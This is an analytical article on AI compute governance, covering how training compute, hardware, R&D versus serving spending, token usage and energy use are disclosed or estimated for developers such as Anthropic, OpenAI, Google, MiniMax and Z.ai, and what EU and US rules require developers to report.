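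The AI Index reports a similar trend. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. A developer can keep its code private and still publish a FLOP total. Missing parameter counts are a bigger problem for estimating compute, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* finds that leading companies have stopped reporting them. It adds that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. Without parameter counts, though, they have to rely on hardware, spending or test scores, which give much wider uncertainty intervals.

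*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) audited the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Software searched each model's description page, linked paper and code for signs of the chips that trained it, and a language model classified the unclear cases. Of the 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia chips, and at least 40% showed no sign of any chip.

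The true rate of disclosure may be lower still. The search treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, but a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Because the sample is based on popularity rather than size, it can also include many small models that matter little for compute governance. Even a clear statement that a developer used H100s isn't enough to calculate the training compute without the number of chips and how many hours they ran.

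Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI lists the training hardware for 38% of the closed models it considers notable. Some of those entries are Epoch AI's inferences, so developers reported the hardware for fewer than 38% of these models. Developers who publish their models don't always disclose the hardware either. News reports say that DeepSeek has trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the company hasn't said so in its technical reports.

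### The largest known training runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released that model more than a year earlier, in July 2025. Epoch AI's summary includes no closed model from 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The lack of a newer record could mean that developers have trained models that large without outsiders being able to tell, or that growth has slowed as they put more effort into other kinds of training.

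### When a factor of three matters

Suppose a researcher estimates a model's training compute at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. The estimate's confidence grade determines whether the model could still be above the threshold. The last column is based on the assumption that the errors are roughly lognormal.

| Grade | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |
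| Likely (factor of 10) | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 | 31% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 37% |

Even with the best grade, the interval around any estimate between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP includes the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is at the lower edge of this range. Three times the simple estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and three times the fuller count is 1.1 × 10^25, just above it. DeepSeek published enough to make an error that large very unlikely, so the model is almost certainly below the threshold. A closed model with the same central estimate would be much harder to classify.

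The largest models are easier to classify. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, the true value would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. Errors also matter less for long-term trends. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth. That is a small shift in a trend that began in 2020, but it can change whether a particular developer has legal duties.

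### What a rough figure would give away

Companies have a commercial reason to keep training details secret. As Denain and Wu point out, developers spend heavily on finding out what works, and a competitor that learns the answer can get similar results for a fraction of the cost. The number of parameters and tokens would show how a company balanced model size against training data, and the chips, hours and utilization would show how efficiently its engineers use their hardware.

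A total in FLOP reveals much less, because many different designs lead to the same total. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 could also come from 100 billion active parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, or from 400 billion and 1.4 trillion. A company could reveal even less by publishing only a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That range would show which side of the threshold a model is on, and it would be about 300 times narrower than the interval on a speculative estimate.

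Even rough figures can do a company some harm. If a developer reported a surprisingly low total for a very capable model, its competitors would learn that a method needing less compute exists, and Denain and Wu note that knowing something is possible can help others focus their efforts. But this applies mainly to companies with an unusual advantage in efficiency, and several developers published their totals for the 2024 transparency index. The commercial argument is therefore a much stronger reason to keep designs and methods secret than to withhold a rounded total.

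Developers would also have to say what the total covers. In the synthetic-data example above, a developer could correctly report either 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which counts only training on the text, or 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which also counts generating it.

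## How do AI companies divide compute between research, training and serving customers?

The training run that produces a released model is the last step in developing it. Engineers first test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. A compute threshold that applies to a single run misses most of this work. A company's total capacity overstates the compute used for development because it includes the chips that serve customers. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of its computing went into new models.

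AI companies seldom publish how they divide their compute. The best evidence comes from the accounts a company must publish before it sells shares on a stock exchange. These accounts report spending in dollars instead of FLOP, using categories meant for investors.

### Final training runs and other research

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In their filings, they disclosed how much each had spent on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimated what share of this spending went to the final training runs of released models, and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

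| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Each of the three companies spent less than a quarter of the money on final training runs. The two Chinese companies reported their own spending totals, but OpenAI's total and the cost of every training run are estimates.

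Companies spend most of a model's budget months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. The choice of dates can matter when a company releases only a few large models. MiniMax's 22.6% share implies about $32 million of final training runs, so excluding one $10 million run would lower the share to about 16%.

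Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each run. Epoch AI's database gives training compute in FLOP, so they calculated how many chip-hours each run would have taken and multiplied that by an hourly price. For example, 10^24 FLOP on H800s at 25% utilization takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15% utilization and $3 an hour, and $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50. They simulated 50,000 combinations of such values. Each simulation applied the same utilization and price to all models, since both probably depend on market conditions. An error in either would affect every run in the same direction.

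MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost is especially uncertain. When Denain and Wu leave out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. They consider this a lower bound, because they removed the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the research behind it. If that research took a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, roughly Hailuo's share of revenue, the corrected figure would be about 18%.

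The spending totals also have problems. Epoch AI elsewhere gives MiniMax's R&D compute spending as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That would leave nothing for the last quarter of 2024, so one of the two figures or periods is probably wrong. If MiniMax spent another $30 million in that quarter, its share would be about 19%. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, not the hardware it owns, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

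These uncertainties matter for a theory Denain and Wu discuss, that companies trailing the leaders can copy methods that already work, so they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax seems to fit the theory and Z.ai doesn't, but most of the difference between them disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

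### Dollar shares and FLOP shares

A company that spends 10% of its R&D compute budget on final training runs probably performs more than 10% of its R&D computation in them. Experiments use chips less efficiently, since jobs fail and chips sit idle while engineers fix mistakes or prepare the next test. Suppose experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs. Each dollar spent on a final run then buys twice as much computation:

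FLOP share of final runs = 10 ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The same assumption raises MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 37%. Final runs would account for most of MiniMax's R&D computation only if its experiments were less than about 30% as efficient as its final runs. For OpenAI, the threshold is about 11%. Final runs are therefore probably a minority of R&D compute when measured in FLOP too, but the percentages would differ.

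### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. It gives the most detailed public account of what a leading American developer spends on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combines Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 with its own estimates:

| Item | Amount | Source |
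|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving paying customers) | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

The last amount is the total minus the two amounts above it. Tom's Hardware concludes that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, and that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. It gives the 27% as a maximum, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

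A year earlier, Anthropic's cost of revenue equaled 44% of its compute spending. Its revenue then grew 14-fold, while its cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold. Better efficiency may explain much of this, but Anthropic also says customers wanted more compute than it could supply, so part of the fall in the serving share may reflect a shortage of chips.

The split also depends on an accounting method that outsiders can't check. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. The R&D portion can also include inference as well as training, because the cost of Anthropic's own engineers using Claude can appear there. That cost could be substantial, since Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026.

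Anthropic doesn't publish several figures that compute governance researchers would want. It names the types of chips it uses (Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs) but doesn't say how many of each. It also doesn't disclose its total power capacity in gigawatts, how much it spent on any particular training run, or how many FLOP the run took.

The results for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai can't fill the last gap. If Anthropic spent between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $5.93 billion on final training runs, those runs cost between $0.57 billion and $1.34 billion. Using Denain and Wu's ranges for price and utilization, and their figure for the H800's speed, this converts to between 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. That total would cover an unknown number of models, and Anthropic uses a different mix of chips.

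### Testing the press estimates

Researchers can also use the prospectus to check estimates they had been using. Epoch AI had relied on the technology publication The Information, which reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers. On revenue of $4.5 billion, this margin implied $2.7 billion of spending on inference. *Anthropic's IPO filings*, by Reuters, gives the corresponding totals from the prospectus, which the news agency saw in September 2026.

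| Anthropic in 2025 | Estimate from press reports | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Total operating expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Everything except compute | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion |

The compute estimate was 7% too low, and some of that difference may arise because the prospectus uses a broader category, "compute and infrastructure". The estimate of other expenses was much less accurate. As a result, compute's share of Anthropic's spending comes to 70% using the press figures but 58% using the accounts. Epoch AI had derived the $9.7 billion from a projected loss before depreciation and certain other costs, which may explain part of the gap. It had also warned that its Anthropic figures were somewhat speculative.

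The half-year accounts provide a partial check on whether the press reports divided compute correctly between training and inference, which a total for the year can't provide. Anthropic's cost of revenue was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, when its gross margin was only 12%. For that cost to reach $2.7 billion for the year, the margin would have had to be about 51% in the second half. That is plausible for a company whose margin reached 85% in the first half of 2026. But if the margin had risen to 70% in late 2025, inference would have cost only about $2 billion for the year, leaving $5.3 billion for training and other uses.

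The accounts also support the idea that Anthropic added much of its reported power capacity late in 2025, which probably explains at least part of the mismatch between that capacity and its cloud spending for the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private businesses, gives Anthropic's compute spending for the first nine months of 2025 as $4.38 billion. Subtracting this from the annual total leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter, or 40% of the year's spending.

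### OpenAI's split

In September 2026, Epoch AI wrote, citing reported figures, that OpenAI had divided its 2025 compute "roughly evenly" between R&D and inference, and that R&D's share had been higher in 2024. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for both years had leaked in June. Zitron (2026) first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and says the *Financial Times* independently verified the documents.

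Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. Jacobs puts OpenAI's cost of revenue at $7.5 billion. About 81% of the cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, also went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If all the money paid to Microsoft was for compute, the split was 64% for R&D and 36% for serving customers.

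The true split could still be even. OpenAI also rents compute from other companies, and it may have bought more of its serving capacity from them. Some of the payments to Microsoft may also have been for something other than compute. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* puts the total paid to Microsoft at about $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing from all suppliers. Either the payments cover more than cloud computing or the $16.3 billion figure was too low. The accounts suggest that somewhat more than half of the compute spending went to R&D.

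OpenAI's 2024 accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent $5 billion on R&D compute that year. Total R&D expenses were $7.81 billion, which would leave about $2.8 billion for staff and other costs. This is a weak check, because an estimate of $4 billion or $6 billion would also fit.

### Why the categories differ

It is tempting to put the companies in one table:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share |
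|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The higher shares for MiniMax and Z.ai make sense because both companies had few paying customers relative to their research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic account for the same activities differently, so the small difference between their shares means very little.

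The largest difference comes from models sold through another company's cloud. Epoch AI explains that when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. Computing for these customers therefore appears in Anthropic's compute costs but not in OpenAI's. Counting it would lower OpenAI's R&D share from 64% to 51%, assuming Epoch AI's upper estimate of 25% extra computing and the same cost per chip.

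Free users also make the split harder to measure. Serving them takes the same computing as serving paying customers, but a company may record the cost as marketing because they bring in no revenue. In the Anthropic table above, moving free access out of the serving column would reduce serving from 34% of compute spending to 27%. The effect can be smaller when there are few free users. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes earlier projections that put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 50% for paying users alone and 47% with free users included.

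### One week later

Even a well-audited filing can become outdated quickly, as Anthropic's did. On November 2, 2026, a week after publishing its prospectus, the company amended it to add the third quarter. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim accounts are unaudited.

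The new figures also show why a rise in spending can't be used to measure a rise in computing capacity. Anthropic's compute spending rose by 76% in the third quarter, from $5.6 billion in the second (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. If short-term compute costs twice as much and Anthropic had used none before, its computing capacity would have grown by only about 31%.

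The first-half split may not apply to the third quarter either. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its existing capacity, so a larger share of the new spending may have gone to serving customers.

Anthropic's minimum future commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within the week. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the October version and got $782 billion to $807 billion, while the amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. About half is due after 2030, and the total includes leases on capacity that Anthropic can't use yet.

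## How much are deployed models used, and by whom?

Spending on inference shows roughly how much computing AI companies buy to serve customers, but not who the customers are or what they use it for. Companies publish some figures on use, usually how many people use a product or how many tokens its models process. Tokens can be words, parts of words, or small units of an image or sound.

### Users, requests and tokens

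Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week, that Google's Gemini and Meta AI have about one billion users each, and that Anthropic's Claude probably has far fewer. Yet Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the number of users is a poor guide to a company's compute.

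Some people use deployed models far more than others. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that only 0.7% of individual users had used Codex, its coding agent, but that Codex accounted for 16.5% of individual users' tokens. The average Codex user therefore used about 24 times as many tokens in Codex alone as the average user did in all of OpenAI's products for individuals. Among business users, 17.3% used Codex, which accounted for 63.3% of their tokens.

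Request counts are also hard to interpret, because one instruction from a user can produce one request or a hundred. An agent works through a task in many steps, and each step can be a separate request to the model. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, puts the number of steps at 20 to 100 per task.

Token counts come closer to measuring the work done, but the computation (FLOP) per token can vary widely with the model and the prompt. Energy use also depends on the chips, since newer chips do more work per watt.

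### Equal tokens, unequal compute

Suppose services A and B each report a billion tokens a day, of which 900 million are input (the text that users and their software send) and 100 million are output (the replies). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a formula for the computation each token takes:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

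The second part is for attention, in which the model compares each new token with earlier ones. The context length is the number of those earlier tokens. Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads, and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each head uses.

Service A has short prompts and a model with 10 billion active parameters. Attention adds little compute, so A needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Service B has a larger model, with 64 attention heads, 60 layers, and d_k and d_v of 128 each. The table adds B's other features one at a time.

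| Service B | Tokens processed | FLOP a day | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, short prompts | 1.0 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 10 times |
| Context averages 100,000 tokens | 1.0 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 20 times |
| 400 million hidden reasoning tokens | 1.4 billion | 5.6 × 10^20 | 28 times |
| 800 million input tokens come from a cache | 0.6 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 12 times |

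Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. This example assumes that B leaves it out of the published count, so the count understates the computation B performs. Caching can make the count overstate computation, because when an agent sends the same long document again with a new question, the provider can reuse the results it saved from the first reading.

In agent work, whether cached tokens are included can affect the token count more than anything else. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark based on coding sessions that Claude Code users agreed to share. In one illustrative request, the model reads 234,900 tokens from the cache and 1,600 new ones, and writes 390. A company could report this request as 236,890 tokens with the cached ones or 1,990 without them, a difference of about 119 times.

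Service B performs 12 times as many operations as Service A, but it might need more than 12 times as many chips, because cached tokens take up memory and the chip has to read them again for every token it generates.

### Published token totals

Google has published the longest series of monthly token totals. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025, and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Google (2025) reported 980 trillion in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that autumn.

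These totals cover all of Google's "surfaces", which presumably include Search, the Gemini app, other products, and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that customers' software uses to access the models. Epoch AI thinks the totals very likely include both input and output tokens. Google didn't explain in its announcement how it counts cached or hidden tokens.

Google also reports API traffic separately. On its *Q4 earnings call*, the company put "direct API use by our customers" at more than 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion the quarter before. By October 2026 the figure was nearly 32 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The measure covers Google's own models, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*, so it excludes other companies' models that customers run on Google's cloud.

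OpenAI and Microsoft have published narrower totals. The table converts them to monthly averages, though they come from different dates.

| Company and date | Published figure | Monthly equivalent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3.2 quadrillion | All "surfaces" |
| Google, October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1.4 quadrillion | APIs for its own models |
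| OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 260 trillion | API, without ChatGPT |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | over 500 trillion a year | 42 trillion | Its Foundry service for developers |

The figures for Google and Microsoft in this table can't be used to compare the companies. Microsoft's figure excludes its Copilot assistants and is a year older than Google's, and traffic in this market grows several-fold each year.

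In May 2026, Google's APIs handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 830 trillion a month. If Google's company-wide total includes these tokens, they made up about a quarter of it. The rest would come mostly from Google's own products, including the summaries in its search results, which many people see without choosing to use AI.

China's statistics bureau put the country's average daily use at several hundred trillion tokens in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers worldwide processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Probably either the two figures count different things or the world total was too low, since China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and could account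 for most of the world's tokens only if its models were very small.

### What samples of use can show

Totals don't show what people use the models for, so researchers study samples. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, published *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, the study found that the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, while agentic coding requests averaged around 25,000 input tokens.

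The study offers a rare view across competing companies, but it covers only customers who choose to use an intermediary. It includes about as many tokens as Google processed in one day in May 2026. Its averages may already be too low for coding agents, because the median request in SemiAnalysis' traces has 142,000 input tokens. Those traces come from volunteers using one product, so they may not be typical either.

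OpenAI and outside economists published a study of ChatGPT in September 2025. They used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The study covered only consumer accounts, not business subscriptions or the API. It also counted messages rather than tokens, which gives little weight to coding agents that use many tokens.

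Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, matches uses of Claude to a list of occupational tasks. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from the Claude app and a million API transcripts. Users handed over whole tasks in about 77% of the API transcripts but in only about half of the app conversations. A study of chatbot users alone would therefore understate how much work companies delegate to AI. These figures are shares of conversations, though, so a short chat counts as much as a long coding session.

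Surveys can cover every company's products at once. Epoch AI surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found in April 2026 that half of employed AI users used AI for work. But people can't report how many tokens they use, and surveys miss software that calls a model automatically.

### How many tokens could the chips produce?

Another approach is to estimate the most that the chips could do. Epoch AI's May 2026 article imagines that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, ran a single model. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. ("Open-weight" means that the developer has published the parameters, so anyone can download and run the model.)

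Inference has two stages. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, which is limited mainly by how fast they calculate. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which is limited mainly by memory speed. Serving many users together saves time, because one fetch works for all of them. For a rack of 72 chips, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, Epoch AI's simplified calculation is:

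time per batch = the larger of (1.5 ms × users) and (869 ms + 0.5 ms × users)

With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds to generate 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 a second. With 869 users, it generates 667,000 a second. Beyond that point, computation limits output, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. An operator who keeps the rack full can therefore get about six times as many tokens from it as one with 100 users.

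Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak calculation speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. After this correction and an allowance for other techniques, a full rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. The results for all the Blackwells depend heavily on prompt length:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second |
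|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The correction is uncertain because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before the correction, the model overestimated test speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest tests.

### Comparing supply with demand

Exponential View's world total works out to about 5 billion tokens a second. If eight of every nine tokens were input, the world's models were generating about 560 million tokens a second, less than 3% of the 20 billion a second that the Blackwells could generate with short prompts.

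The calculation gives a theoretical ceiling for one model, which does not mean that 97% of the chips were idle. Many were training models, waiting for installation or running larger models than Kimi K2.6. Shortages can also occur when usage is well below the ceiling. Two months after the article appeared, Google's chief executive said the company was still "supply constrained" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Anthropic had cut usage limits at busy times.

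Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens software developers might want. About 14 million developers use AI daily. Meta's employees each used the equivalent of about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million developers matched Meta's usage, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, rising to about 4 billion if they each used 25 million a day.

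The upper figure assumes that 14 million people would each spend the maximum that one rich company allows. It also assumes prompts of 25,000 tokens, a length at which the Blackwells could supply 6 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI warns that the chips would struggle if prompts averaged 128,000 tokens, but longer prompts would also make each answer more expensive, so $300 would buy fewer answers.

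The argument for a coming shortage depends more on growth. Epoch AI estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If demand started at a tenth of supply, it would catch up in about two years. But Google's token total grew only 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and at that rate catching up would take more than three years. Both rates are faster than supply growth, so demand does seem to be gaining on supply, but a token total can also grow because a company switches to smaller models or counts more cached text. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes articles in this series as informal analyses that represent their authors' views.

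### Why agentic capacity grew faster than computing power

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that global capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while global 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the estimate compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026.

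Epoch AI measured agentic capacity with a new Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the chip's calculation speed, the size and speed of its memory, and its connections to other chips. The index suits agents better than the May calculation, in which chips read every prompt from the beginning.

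Newer chips improved most on these features. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a far larger advantage than it has in 8-bit speed. Blackwells made up half of the world's 8-bit computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its agentic capacity. A researcher who used H100 equivalents to track how many agents the world could run would therefore have missed much of the growth.

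The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies had sold. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, achieved about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate wouldn't change. If only Blackwells did, and the 2025 total had included none of them, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. That total did include some Blackwells, so growth would be higher than 2.9-fold, but it could still be well below 4.6-fold.

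Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. Nvidia's next system, the VR200, should also be only about 2.2 times better per chip than the GB300.

The index measures what the hardware could do if its owners used it for this kind of work. Google's API traffic also grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, from 7 billion to 32 billion tokens a minute. That traffic is actual use, but it covers only one company and includes every kind of request, so the match doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figure.

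### Energy per request

Electricity data provides only a limited link between use and computing, although data centers' power is partly visible from outside. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure covered the AI chips, the servers' ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and overhead such as cooling, but not training, video generation or API requests. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

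A median is the middle value, so it doesn't change however large the largest values are. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten are long research tasks that use 10 watt-hours each. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is about 1.2, so the prompts use about five times as much energy in total as you would get by multiplying the median by 100.

ChatGPT shows how far off a total based on the median could be. According to the study of its conversations, users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At 0.24 watt-hours each, these would draw only about 26 megawatts on average. OpenAI reported 600 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1,900 at the end of 2025.

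ChatGPT's messages may use more energy than Gemini's, and OpenAI also needs power for research and API customers. Even so, the calculated use accounts for less than 5% of the capacity at either date. Google's figure is useful for understanding the footprint of an ordinary question, but it gives almost no indication of how much electricity AI uses in total.

### The least visible uses

Nobody has a central count of how much people use open-weight models. Pichai said in July 2026 that users had downloaded Gemma, Google's family of small open models, more than 900 million times. A single download could lead to one afternoon's use on a laptop or to a service with millions of customers, and software often downloads the same model repeatedly. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, so this uncounted use isn't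 limited to weak models.

Private business use is slightly more visible when it goes through a large cloud company. Nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, and more than 2,000 each processed over 100 billion. Together they processed at least 650 trillion tokens, but Google named only a few customers and gave no totals for those customers. A company that rents chips to run an open-weight model may leave even less evidence, because the cloud provider can bill by the hour without counting tokens. If the company owns the chips, there may be no outside record of its use.

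AI companies' own use of their models is also growing quickly. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, six times as many as Google processed across all its products in a month in 2024. If Meta's staff used another company's models, these tokens may appear in that company's API total. If they used Meta's own models, the tokens may not appear in any published total.

Epoch AI estimated that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in six months. Even if OpenAI published its internal use twice a year, each figure could be badly out of date before the next one appeared.

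## What do governments collect, and why is so little of it public?

Governments can order companies to report figures that outsiders have to estimate. The European Union and the United States have started doing this for parts of the AI industry, but most of the reports are confidential, and some of the most useful figures don't appear in any of them. The table shows the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

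| Record | Who reports | To whom | Status | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP | Developer | European Commission | In force since August 2025 | A list of models, with exceptions for trade secrets |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Developer | Authorities and companies that build on the model | In force | Nothing |
| Summary of the content used for training | Developer | The public | In force | The whole summary |
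| License-free shipments of advanced chips to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries | Seller | US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | In force since November 2026 | Nothing |
| Energy use of data centers of 1 MW or more | Operator | US Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Proposed for 2027 | Totals only |

### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally counts as a model "with systemic risk". *Article 52*, a European Commission page with the current legal text, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or after the developer learns that it will. Developers often know this in advance, which starts the two weeks earlier. For example, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that takes 100 days at a steady speed passes the threshold on day 20, but a developer that knew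 its plan from the start has to notify the Commission by day 14.

A developer's notice to the Commission must include enough information to show that the model meets the requirement. The Commission should therefore be receiving evidence of training compute, which outsiders can often estimate only to within a factor of 10 or more. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model itself, but it must first learn that the model exists.

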